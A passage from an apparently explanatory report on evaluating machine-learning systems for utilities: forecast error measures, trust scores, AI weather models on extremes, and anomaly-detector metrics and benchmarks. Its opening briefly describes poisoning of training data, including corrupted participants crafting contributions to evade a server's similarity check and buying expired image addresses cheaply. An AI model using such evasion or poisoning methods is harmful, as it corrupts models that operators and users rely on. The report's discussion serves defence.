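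In Kabashkin's simulation with six corrupted participants, the similarity between their contributions and those of the healthy participants had fallen to about 0.42 by round 50, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. The similarity among the healthy participants' contributions stayed above 0.90. A server could easily detect this difference, but an attacker who knew about the check could design contributions that resemble the healthy ones.

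The same study tested ways to repair the model, and these restored an average of 93.4 per cent of its accuracy over 10 runs. But the repair began with the six sources of the corruption already identified. The figure therefore measures how well a company could recover after finding the sources, not its chances of finding them.

Poisoning a utility's own sensor archive usually requires access to its systems or a supplier's. Public data are easier to reach, which matters for language and image models trained on web material. Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy addresses that have expired. The NSA reports that gaining control of enough images for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. Publishers can defend against this by attaching a hash to every item, provided that users discard items that don't match.

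NIST released a new draft of its guide to attacks on machine-learning systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft defines terms for attacks and describes defences. It builds on earlier editions, including one from March 2025 that also discusses the limits of some defences. SecurityWeek reported that NIST had warned in an earlier edition that no foolproof protection existed. An operator can already use the draft's terms to ask a supplier which attacks it has tested against and what happened, since a claim like "protected against poisoning" is too vague on its own.

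### Scores that combine the checks

Managers often want a single number that summarises the six checks. A composite trust score combines several measures of data quality, commonly as a weighted average, and software may reject data that score below a threshold. The average can hide a serious fault. Suppose an archive scores 0.99 for completeness, 0.98 for timeliness and 0.97 for consistency, but only 30 per cent of its readings come from sensors in calibration. With equal weights, the average is 0.81, so the archive would pass a threshold of 0.8. Setting a separate minimum for each measure avoids this.

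Some experimental evidence supports composite scores. Gopinath and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Byabazaire, O'Hare and Delaney added noise to shared sensor data and computed a trust score from measures of the data's quality. As the score fell, the error in a model's predictions rose, with a correlation of −0.95 (−1 would be an exact straight-line relationship).

This result does not validate the score in general, because the added noise affected both the score and the prediction error. As a researcher adds more noise, any quality score that detects noise will fall and the prediction error will usually rise, so the two will correlate strongly. The score may still miss other faults. If a sensor always reads 15 per cent high, its readings can have no gaps, arrive on time and show no added scatter, so a score based on those properties would stay high while the predictions got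 worse. The correlation also does not show at what score an operator should stop using the data.

A more demanding test would use faults that the score's designers did not consider, such as constant offsets, swapped sensor names and wrong failure dates, at sites not used in its design. The tester would count how often the score accepts bad data and rejects good data, and would check whether it predicts error better than a simple measure such as the share of missing values. The test needs correct values for comparison, which most shared sensor data lack, according to the review *Data Quality and Trust*. A utility can create a small set of them by installing freshly calibrated instruments beside a sample of its sensors.

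### Representing missing evidence as uncertainty

A single score also cannot distinguish bad data from data that nobody has checked. Subjective logic, a method of reasoning with incomplete evidence, does this by replacing the score with three numbers that add up to 1. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic*, apply it to training data. In its basic form, r is the number of pieces of evidence for a statement, s is the number against it, and W is a constant, usually 2:

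belief = r ÷ (r + s + W)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W ÷ (r + s + W)

Suppose the generator company checks 10 fault labels against photographs of the worn parts and finds that nine are correct. Belief in the labels is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, disbelief is 0.08 and uncertainty is 0.17. If it had checked 100 labels and found 90 correct, the figures would be 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02, although the percentage of correct labels would be 90% in both cases. If it had checked none, uncertainty would be 1. High uncertainty is a reason to check more labels, while high disbelief is a reason to correct or remove them.

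The formula, a form of standard Bayesian statistics, assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If one engineer made all 10 labels on the same afternoon, the company has less evidence than 10 independent labels would provide, and the true uncertainty is higher than the formula calculates.

Ouattara and colleagues tested a variant of the method on more than 50,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They measured only class balance, as a stand-in for lack of bias. After they added artificial examples of the rarer signs, belief rose from 0.50 to 0.64 and disbelief fell from 0.11 to 0. A model's overall accuracy barely changed, from 95.2 to 95.1 per cent, though its accuracy on signs other than warning signs rose from 90.0 to 91.7 per cent.

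These belief figures depend on a tolerance that the researchers chose. With perfect balance, each class would contain 2.3 per cent of the photographs, and the researchers accepted anything within two percentage points of that. A class with 0.4 per cent of the photographs therefore counted as balanced, as did one with 4.3 per cent, more than 10 times as many. They chose the tolerance from a range in which the result was stable, but at the top of that range even a class with no photographs would count as balanced. A utility that sorts its records by operating state would need to base its tolerance on the number of examples the model needs in each state.

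*Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic* (2025), by the same team, examines labels using everyday images, each labelled by about 50 people. Average belief rose from 0.69 with five labels per image to 0.92 with 50, while uncertainty fell from 0.29 to 0.04. The correlation between belief and disagreement among the labellers was −1.00, stronger than Byabazaire's result, but it has to be −1 when every image has the same number of labels, because the formula computes belief directly from the number of people who agree. Testing whether high belief goes with correct labels would require a source of truth other than the labellers' own votes.

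## Measuring forecasts of demand, weather and renewable output

Forecasting is the easiest of the three jobs to score, because the outcome is usually known within hours or days. An operator with sound records can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. Choosing the measure is hard, because forecasts can have a small average error and still leave a grid short of power on the days that matter most.

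### The main measures

The error in any hour is the forecast minus the actual value. The table lists the main ways to turn errors into a score.

| Measure | Calculation | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the error, ignoring its sign | Choosing a forecast for routine scheduling |
| Bias | Average error, keeping its sign | Correcting a forecast that regularly runs high or low |
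| Skill score | 1 − (error of the new forecast ÷ error of the baseline) | Replacing the existing method, or keeping it |
| Pinball loss | Size of the error, with different weights for forecasts that are too low and too high | Setting reserve at a chosen level of risk |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | Distance between a full range of predicted outcomes and the actual one | Choosing between forecasts that express uncertainty |
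| Interval coverage | Share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted range | Deciding whether to rely on that range |

A forecast that is 400 MW too high in one hour and 400 MW too low in the next has a mean absolute error of 400 MW and no bias. If it is 400 MW too low in both hours, the mean absolute error is the same but the bias is −400 MW, which the operator can remove by adding 400 MW to every forecast.

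A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means one no better than the baseline, and a negative score means a worse one. NESO's solar research model had an error of 233 MW, compared with 650 MW for the older model, so its skill score against the older model was 0.64. If a simple rule had an error of 300 MW, the research model's score against that rule would be only 0.22, so the score depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

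### How a better average can hide a worse system

Suppose forecast A has a mean absolute error of 500 MW over a year and forecast B has 550 MW. In the 20 hours of highest demand, A is 3,000 MW too low and B is 1,200 MW too low. Those hours contribute only about 7 MW (20 × 3,000 ÷ 8,760) to A's yearly mean, so A still looks better overall. But if the operator holds 2,000 MW of reserve, A leaves the grid 1,000 MW short in each of those hours, while B leaves 800 MW to spare.

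Winter Storm Elliott, at Christmas 2022, showed how large such errors can be. The storm contributed to power cuts for millions of customers in the eastern United States, according to FERC, the federal energy regulator. Power Magazine reports that one grid operator's day-ahead forecast for 23 December was as much as 11.6 per cent too low. Two operators' forecasts for the next day were up to 5 per cent too low. PJM, a grid operator that serves more than 65 million people, made an early forecast of the 23 December peak that was 14 per cent too low, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*.

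Wellheads and gas equipment froze just as demand rose, so the forecasts were not the only problem. But a significant majority of short-term and next-day forecasts underestimated the peak, according to *Winter Storm Elliott report highlights reliability impact to electric and natural gas*, from the regional reliability body MRO. The energy consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that grid forecasts should be judged by their misses rather than by average percentage error.

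An operator can act on this by choosing the critical hours in advance and separately reporting errors in the harmful direction. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, does something similar in its *Forecast Variability Report* (2026), which rates the risk of forecast error two days ahead. The risk is high if demand could exceed the forecast by more than 3,000 MW, or if wind or solar output could fall short by that much. For net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, the threshold is 4,000 MW. For the peak hours of 12 July 2026, ERCOT rated the risk low for demand but high for solar and net load, so a good demand forecast alone would not have been enough.

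### Forecasts that include their own uncertainty

A single number cannot tell a control room how much reserve to hold. A quantile forecast can, because it gives a level that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. Pinball loss scores it. For a quantile q, a forecast f and an outcome y:

loss = q × (y − f) if the outcome is above the forecast

loss = (1 − q) × (f − y) if it is below

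For August 2025, ERCOT estimated a 50 per cent chance that peak demand would stay below 81,400 MW and a 90 per cent chance that it would stay below about 85,700 MW. The actual peak was 83,876 MW, according to Texas RE, which monitors the reliability of the Texas grid. The quantile loss for the 50 per cent forecast is 0.5 × 2,476, or 1,238 MW. For the 90 per cent forecast it is 0.1 × 1,845, or 185 MW, because that forecast is meant to be too high nine times out of ten. If ERCOT had put the 90 per cent level at 82,000 MW, the loss would have been 0.9 × 1,876, or 1,688 MW. Forecasters should be compared by their average loss over many days, because a single peak is not enough to tell which is better.

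The right quantile depends on the cost of each kind of error. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, give the standard result:

q = cost of under-forecasting ÷ (cost of under-forecasting + cost of over-forecasting)

If a missing megawatt-hour costs nine times as much as a surplus one, the operator should plan for the 90th percentile. Planning for the 97.5th percentile implies that a missing megawatt-hour costs 39 times as much.

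The CRPS extends this idea to every quantile. Weather services usually express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible outcome. For an ensemble, the CRPS is the average distance between its members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members (counting each member's zero distance from itself). If three members predict 900, 1,000 and 1,100 MW of wind power and the outcome is 1,050 MW, the score is 83 − 44, or 39 MW. A single forecast of 1,000 MW would score worse, at 50 MW, its absolute error. The CRPS therefore rewards a spread that reflects the real uncertainty, but the second term is too small to make up for spreading the members far too widely.

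Coverage is easier to explain to control-room staff. A 95 per cent interval should contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time. A forecaster can always achieve this by making the interval uselessly wide, so coverage should be reported with the average width. Good coverage over a year can also hide failures at peak demand. If 2.5 per cent of hourly outcomes fall above the interval, that is 219 hours a year, which could include all 20 of the highest-demand hours. The operator should check coverage separately for those hours and keep checking it while the system is in use, as conditions change.

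### Machine-learned weather models on ordinary and record-breaking days

Errors in demand and renewable forecasts often start with errors in the weather forecast. Forecasts of Winter Storm Elliott changed significantly from one run to the next and were wrong about the cold front's timing and strength, according to ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023).

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has since put a machine-learned model, AIFS, into operation alongside its physics-based one. The physics-based model solves equations for the atmosphere, while AIFS has learned from decades of records how one state of the weather leads to the next. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors for most variables were 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics-based model's at ranges of up to 15 days. ECMWF announced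 upgrades to both models in May 2026, so the gap may have changed.

Machine learning does not equally improve all the weather forecasts that matter most to a power company. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the model's forecasts of sunlight at the surface and wind at 100 metres, roughly the height of a turbine, are as good as physics-based forecasts made about a day later. But the wind result uses ECMWF's own analysis, a computed estimate of past weather, as ground truth. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, checked the ensemble version against weather stations and found that it was better for temperature but worse for wind at 10 metres. A wind-farm owner should therefore test AIFS wind forecasts against measurements at the farm.

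Whether such models can forecast unprecedented weather is more contentious. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading machine-learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The paper defines a record as a value beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for that place and calendar month. By that definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records and tens of thousands of cold and wind records.

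Most of the machine-learned models had smaller errors than the physics-based forecast over the whole year, but the physics-based forecast was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The machine-learned models underestimated record heat, and their error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped at the hottest day in the training data. In an interview for Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

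In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. Machine-learned models that give a single forecast often learn by minimising squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 35°C or 41°C, the best answer under that rule is 38°C, so such a model will rarely predict a record. The physics-based forecast is a single simulation, which may reach 41°C. Scoring only the days when a record occurred favours the physics-based forecast further, because a forecaster who predicted record heat every day would also do well on those days. Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this second problem. They also compared the models on cases in which both predicted a record and used measures that count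 false alarms, and the physics-based forecast still did better.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. At three days ahead, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better, was 25 per cent lower for Google's WeatherNext 2 than for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and 17 per cent lower for WeatherGen, another machine-learned model. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For the machine-learned ensembles, the range was 9 to 21 per cent.

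A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble reduced its CRPS by 14 per cent and cut the share of records it missed to between 9 and 16 per cent. But the corrected ensemble predicted about 39 per cent more records than occurred. A utility should use a corrected physics-based forecast as its baseline, or it may credit a new model with gains that a much simpler method could provide.

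The ranking also depends on the choice of ground truth. Two standard reconstructions of 2022's weather contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, and only 317,268 appear in both. The machine-learned models clearly did better on the reconstruction that matched their final training data, but results on the other were mixed. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the records there were hotter than every forecast in their ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

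For heat, this is better evidence than the earlier comparison because it tests the kind of forecast a grid operator needs, but it covers one year and does not test cold or wind. *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 storms in seven machine-learned models. The models matched ECMWF's physics-based forecast on the storms' paths but had a persistent error in their intensity. In Storm Éowyn in January 2025, according to slides by Magnusson, AIFS located the strongest winds better but put them at 33 metres per second instead of 46. The force of wind grows with the square of its speed, so a network company using the lower figure would have expected about half the wind load on its lines.

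This weakness may not last. According to the abstract in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, Google's WeatherNext Cyclones, which also trained on a database of past tropical cyclones, gains a day or more of lead time over leading operational models when forecasting intensity as well as path.

Forecast accuracy also depends on local terrain. *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes* (Gascón, 2026) found that AIFS gave far fewer false alarms of extreme cold than the physics-based model on flat land in Europe, but many more false alarms of extreme heat in mountainous areas. At one valley station, AIFS's winter forecasts three days ahead were 5°C too warm on average because it missed the cold air that settles there at night. A utility that relied on these forecasts to heat homes in such a valley would underestimate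 demand on the coldest nights.

### What grid operators' evaluations show

NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) describes the tests behind the solar figures. The team trained its models on data from 2020 and tested them on data from 2021. The 64 per cent cut in error applies to forecasts up to two hours ahead, not to the 36-hour forecasts that the control room also receives. A later model reduced the error from 233 to 190 MW on the same test year. The project ran thousands of experiments, and if the team also used the 2021 data to choose among them, the chosen model's reported error is probably somewhat too low.

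Adding weather ensembles reduced the average error by 5 per cent and large errors, which matter more for setting reserve, by up to 12 per cent. When NESO ran the forecasts through its reserve-setting model on past data, the reserve fell by almost 100 MW. This reduction is closer to a measure of the forecasts' value than any error score, provided that the smaller reserve would have covered shortfalls as often as the larger one.

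It also allows a rough check of the claimed saving of £30 million a year. To save that much by holding 100 MW less reserve in every hour of the year, NESO would have to save about £34 per megawatt per hour, or about twice that if the cut applied only in daylight. NESO could compare these figures with the prices it pays. Reserve may not be the only source of savings, since pv magazine describes the £30 million as a reduction in imbalance costs.

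Hong and Lee, of the company Gramm AI, tested several neural networks on two years of demand data from California's grid operator, CAISO. They trained each model on past data, tested it on the following weeks, then added those weeks to the training data and repeated the process. This imitates real use better than a random split, which would let a model train on data from after the test period. The best model's day-ahead forecasts had an average error of 3.68 per cent, but models with similar average errors needed noticeably different amounts of reserve.

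Hong and Lee define the reserve requirement as the amount that would cover the shortfall in 99.5 per cent of hours. This is much more useful than an average, but it leaves out the worst 44 hours of the year. Forecast A's 20 disastrous hours would all fall within those 44, so an operator should also report the largest errors. During a heatwave in July 2024, for example, CAISO's forecast of peak demand missed by 3,211 MW, according to an analysis that Hong and Lee cite.

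Hong and Lee also found that a model can look safer without becoming more accurate. When they trained models to avoid forecasts that were too low, large shortfalls became rarer, but in the worst case the bias rose from +109 to +1,862 MW because the model had raised its forecasts. An operator who followed those forecasts would have paid for power that nobody needed. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety" and prevent it by penalising bias during training. A supplier that reports a lower reserve requirement should therefore report the bias too.

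CAISO uses predicted ranges to set reserves. ESIG (2024), an association of grid engineers, describes CAISO's day-ahead design, in which a statistical model estimates the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the error in the net load forecast for each hour. In CAISO's trials, this method needed less reserve on average than an older one to achieve about the same coverage, but *Capturing net load uncertainty* (Motley, 2023) reports that their coverage differed widely on the most extreme days.

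Coverage can also fail when an operator uses a model for the wrong time range. CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Metrics Report covering Q1 2026* (2026) describes an hourly check that each area has enough flexible capacity. The check's model was trained on errors that develop over 45 to 55 minutes, but the check relies on forecasts made up to 102.5 minutes ahead. CAISO's market monitor found that the predicted range contained the actual error much less often at the end of the hour than at the start.

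### Measuring value in money and lost supply

A more accurate forecast is not always more valuable, because the cost of an error depends on its direction, its timing and what the operator can do about it. An operator can measure value by replaying archived forecasts, as suggested earlier for NESO, and adding up what each forecast would have cost in reserve held and demand not met. Engineers call unmet demand unserved energy and price it at the value of lost load, an estimate of what a power cut costs customers per megawatt-hour.

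With 2,000 MW of reserve, forecast A leaves 20,000 megawatt-hours of demand unserved (20 hours × 1,000 MW), which costs £200 million at an illustrative £10,000 per megawatt-hour. Forecast B leaves none unserved, if its errors never exceed the reserve in other hours. B's average error is 50 MW larger, and correcting the extra error over 8,760 hours at £20 per megawatt-hour costs about £9 million. B is therefore worth far more to the grid, despite its higher mean absolute error.

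The £200 million is an upper limit, because a real control room would first import power or pay large users to reduce demand. The replay should include those steps at their actual prices. It should also cover several years, since a year without a severe storm or heatwave would make A look like the better purchase.

The operator could instead keep forecast A and hold another 1,000 MW of reserve. At £10 per MW per hour, doing so all year would cost about £88 million. If A came with a reliable warning of which 20 hours were uncertain, the operator could buy the extra reserve only for those hours, at a cost of £200,000.

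## Measuring detectors of faults, leaks and intrusions

Unlike a forecast, a detector of leaks or intrusions may run for months before an event occurs that it can be scored on. Its score also depends on whether the evaluator counts minutes, alarms or whole events, so the same detector can look good by one count and nearly useless by another.

Suppose a detector checks a plant once a minute for a year in which ten events, such as leaks, last an hour each. It flags 95 per cent of the 600 event minutes and 0.1 per cent of the 525,000 normal minutes, giving 570 correct flags and 525 false ones.

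| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Flagged event minutes ÷ all event minutes | 570 ÷ 600 = 95% |
| Precision | Flagged event minutes ÷ all flagged minutes | 570 ÷ 1,095 = 52% |
| False-alarm rate | Flagged normal minutes ÷ all normal minutes | 525 ÷ 525,000 = 0.1% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of an event to the first flag | About a minute, if the missed minutes are scattered |

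F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It gives them equal weight, although a missed leak and a wasted inspection rarely cost the same. As with Singapore's leaks, accuracy does not show whether the detector works, because it classifies 99.89 per cent of all minutes correctly and a detector that never raised an alarm would do the same.

An average delay covers only the events the detector found, so a detector that catches two obvious leaks immediately and misses eight slow ones will have an excellent average. Reports should always give the number of missed events beside the average. For faults that develop slowly, the useful figure is the warning time. An alarm five days before a generator fails is correct, but too late for planners who need 30 days' notice.

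### When most alarms are false

The precision of 52 per cent counts flagged minutes, but staff respond to alarms. If they treat all the flags during one event as a single alarm, the detector raises ten real alarms in the year. If the 525 false flags are scattered, each is a separate alarm, and only 10 of 535 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are real. If the false flags come in runs of 35 minutes, there are only 15 false alarms, and 40 per cent of all alarms are real. A precision figure therefore means little until the supplier explains how it groups flags into alarms.

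The cause is the low base rate, which is how often the event occurs before anyone considers an alarm. For a base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f, Bayes' theorem gives:

share of flags that are real = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When the base rate b is tiny, most alarms are false unless the false-alarm rate f is tiny too. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this to a small computer network that produced a million log records a day. It assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be. Recall matters much less. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, cutting recall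 from 100 to 70 per cent lowers the share of real alarms only from 66 to 58 per cent.

Axelsson chose these inputs as reasonable guesses. A waterworks probably faces fewer intrusion attempts, so a larger share of its alarms would be false. With one intrusion a year instead of two a day, only one in 366 of the stricter detector's alarms would be correct. Axelsson also believed, but did not test, that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a system, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate them all.

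### Point adjustment

Researchers often test detectors on time series (readings in time order) labeled with the start and end of each event. A detector may flag only part of an event, but a single flag can be enough to send out a crew, so many researchers adopted point adjustment. If the detector flags at least one moment of an event, the evaluator counts every moment of that event as flagged before calculating precision and recall.

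The adjustment greatly inflates the scores of detectors that fire at random. Suppose events last 60 steps each and make up 12 per cent of the data, and a detector fires at random 5 per cent of the time. Before adjustment, its recall is 0.05 and its precision is 0.12, so its F1 is 0.07. The chance that it fires at least once during a 60-step event is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent, so adjustment raises its recall to 0.95. Precision rises to 0.72, because every step of a detected event counts as a correct flag, while false flags are still counted one step at a time. F1 rises to 0.82. With events ten times as long, a detector that fired at random 1 per cent of the time would have an adjusted F1 of 0.96.

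*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed the same effect on standard test data. On SWaT and WADI, two sets of readings from small-scale water plants, random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969 and 0.965, while the best of seven published methods reached 0.935 and 0.855. Without adjustment, the random scores fell to 0.216 and 0.109, about what a detector would get by flagging every second of the test.

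*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) had already reported adjusted scores of 0.74 to 0.85 for a random detector on three other benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also explained that the effect is weaker when events are short, because a random detector then has fewer chances to hit each one. On server data whose events averaged 90 steps, random scores reached only 0.804, and several published methods did better.

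When an industrial detector has a reported F1 above 0.9, readers therefore need to know whether the researchers used point adjustment. If they did, the score is evidence of skill only when it is clearly higher than a random detector's score under the same rule.

### What replaced it

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, PA%K, in which an event earns full credit only if the detector flags more than K per cent of it. At K = 20, the random detector in the example above drops back to an F1 of about 0.07. But the choice of K is arbitrary, and credit jumps sharply at the threshold. At K = 20, a detector that flags 19 per cent of an event gets credit for 19 per cent, while one that flags 21 per cent gets credit for all of it. They suggest averaging over every K from 0 to 100. On SWaT, the average was 0.88 for a trained neural network and 0.41 for random scores.

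*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another fix, a time limit, under which an event counts as detected only if the first flag comes within a fixed number of steps. This suits a burst main, where a correct alarm after six hours is of little use. Where one warning at any time during the event is enough, the paper recommends the composite F-score, which calculates recall by event but precision by time step. The random detector then keeps its recall of 0.95, but its precision stays at 0.12, so its score is 0.21. The composite score is easy to explain to a manager and hard to inflate, but it ignores how early the warning came.

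Range-based measures compare whole stretches of time. *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (Tatbul, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended precision and recall to ranges and let the user adjust the scoring. According to *PATE* (2024), the score can depend on whether the detector found an event at all, how much of the event it covered, which part it covered, and whether it broke one event into several alarms. This flexibility is useful to an operator who knows what matters at a particular plant, but two suppliers can both report "range-based F1" and have calculated it differently.

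The enhanced time-series aware precision and recall (eTaPR) sets minimum overlaps between alarms and events. By default, faster_etapr, a library that computes it, requires correct alarms to cover at least 10 per cent of an event and at least half of each alarm to fall within a detected event. For a one-hour event, six minutes of alarm are enough, but a three-hour alarm that includes the whole event fails because only a third of it overlaps. The second requirement guards against detectors that fire constantly or stay on too long. However, a single one-minute alarm during the same event would not count, even if it led an operator to shut a valve in time, so the minimum overlap should depend on how staff use the alarm.

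*OIPR* (2025) objects more generally to both families of score. Counting moments favours a detector that is good only at long events, while counting events can be misleading when a detector breaks one event into many fragments. No setting of the formula removes this conflict, because the two counts measure different things.

Affiliation scores, another alternative, depend on how close in time alarms are to events. Their designers meant them to resist random alarms, but the results are mixed. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), random anomaly scores on SWaT got an affiliation F1 of 69.4 out of 100, compared with 61.5 for a standard statistical method. The statistical method had a much higher ordinary F1, at 34.8 compared with 7.9 for the random scores.

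*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the newer scores on six benchmarks, not including SWaT or WADI. In a single run, a random detector reached 90 per cent of the best real detector's affiliation F1 on at most 11 per cent of the series. When Lyu kept the best of several random attempts, the random detector reached that level on a quarter of the series after three attempts and on 98 per cent after 41. PA%K and scores based on precision and recall hardly rose, except on one benchmark after many attempts. These results don't contradict the SWaT result, because random scores can beat a weak detector and still fall well short of the best one. A buyer should ask how many versions a supplier tried before reporting a score.

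Lyu found a similar weakness, after about 9 to 11 attempts, in scores based on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every alarm threshold, and the area under it is a popular summary because nobody has to choose a threshold. But neither axis reflects the base rate. On WADI, in the same 2025 comparison, isolation forest, a common method, scored 85 out of 100 for the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scored 51. On a measure built from precision and recall, which is closer to what a control room would experience, it scored only 20, and guessing scored 6.

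### The test sets

Much of the evidence about industrial detectors comes from a few public data sets. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 609 papers published up to 2021 that proposed ways to detect intrusions in industrial systems. Only a third used any public data. SWaT appeared in 9 per cent of them and a gas-pipeline set in 11.8 per cent. WADI and HAI, which covers several kinds of industrial process, each appeared in about 1 per cent.

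The SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) dataset comes from a small working treatment plant with six stages and about 50 sensors and actuators. Researchers ran the plant normally for seven days and attacked it over the next four, for example by shutting down a pump. The WADI (Water Distribution) dataset comes from a physical model of a city water network with 123 sensors and actuators, which ran for 16 days with attacks in the last two. Both systems use real pumps and pipes, so their data is better than data from a pure simulation. But the attacks are few, and the researchers did not repeat any of the 36 in SWaT, so nobody can measure how reliably a detector catches a particular kind of attack.

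Lamberts and colleagues found that one attack makes up 63 per cent of the attack data in SWaT, which is nearly ten hours. A detector that found only this attack, missed the other 35 and raised no false alarms would have an unadjusted F1 of 0.77. Several of the neural networks that Kim and colleagues compared scored between 0.77 and 0.80. We can't tell from these scores alone whether those networks found many attacks or mostly the long one. One network that Lamberts and colleagues tested missed the long attack and had poor recall, although it found most of the others.

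The labels are uncertain too. The effects of an attack on SWaT can take time to appear and can continue after the attack ends, until the process settles. An alarm during this recovery counts as a false alarm, although an operator would probably want it.

The share of attack time is also unrealistic, at about 12 per cent of SWaT's test data and 6 per cent of WADI's. A detector that catches 95 per cent of event time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal time would have a precision of 93 per cent on SWaT, but only about 10 per cent at the plant in the first example, where events fill 0.11 per cent of the year. Recall and the false-alarm rate may carry over from a benchmark to a plant if conditions are similar, but precision and F1 will not, so an operator should recalculate them with the plant's own base rate.

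Test sets outside the water sector have similar flaws. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined popular test sets from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others. They concluded that most of the series had at least one of four faults: anomalies so obvious that one line of code could find them, too many anomalies, wrong labels, or anomalies bunched near the end. They wrote that much of the field's apparent progress may be "illusionary" and released a replacement archive. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) treats the last fault as less serious, because machines do tend to run normally and then fail. However, a detector could still exploit this pattern by guessing that the end of every record is abnormal.

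Reporting practice adds to the confusion. Lamberts and colleagues counted 186 different measures and variants. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall gave no figure that reflected false alarms, so a detector that raised an alarm constantly could have scored 100 per cent on recall. Another 157 papers gave no numerical score. On average, a paper compared its detector with only 0.5 others, although shared data and measures would have allowed at least six comparisons.

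### What simple baselines achieve

Kim and colleagues tried two baselines that involve no learning. One used the size of the sensor readings as the alarm score. The other used a neural network with random, untrained weights, which gives much the same result because its outputs are close to zero. On SWaT, the baselines scored an unadjusted F1 of 0.781 and 0.789. Only two of the seven published methods did better, with 0.791 and 0.81. On WADI, the baselines scored 0.353 and 0.331, and only one method beat them, a network that learns how sensors relate to each other, with 0.57. Many attacks push a reading to an extreme, and a detector can find those without learning.

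All these figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would perform in operation, because the researchers chose each threshold by looking at the test data, while an operator has to set it before the events happen.

Other comparisons had similar results. *Position* (2024) reports that principal component analysis (PCA), an old method that learns which readings normally rise and fall together, beat more elaborate models on SWaT, WADI and a set of server data. Lamberts and colleagues rescored five published detectors on SWaT, and simple boundary checks scored highest on the F1 version of eTaPR. Another detector, which searches for rules that always hold in normal operation, led on many of the other scores. But when Lamberts and colleagues plotted its alarms over time, they found so many brief false alarms that they judged it the least usable of the five. Buyers should ask for a plot like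 this, since it takes almost no effort to make.

Newer papers report higher scores. *ASTRO* (2026) combines a network that models links between sensors with software that learns to adjust the alarm threshold. It reports an F1 of 0.990 on SWaT and 0.789 on WADI, where the best earlier method in its comparison scored 0.650. The WADI result would be a large improvement on the simple baselines.

The SWaT result is harder to interpret. The researchers also ran the model on 496,800 seconds of normal operation and reported "around 96% true positives". A record without attacks cannot contain true positives, so the figure probably means the model left 96 per cent of the seconds unflagged. If so, the model raised false alarms for nearly an hour a day. At that rate, its F1 on SWaT's attack data could not exceed about 0.88, even if it caught every attack. Either the two tests used different alarm settings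 or the 96 per cent means something else, and a buyer would need to know which.

### Leak detection on pipelines

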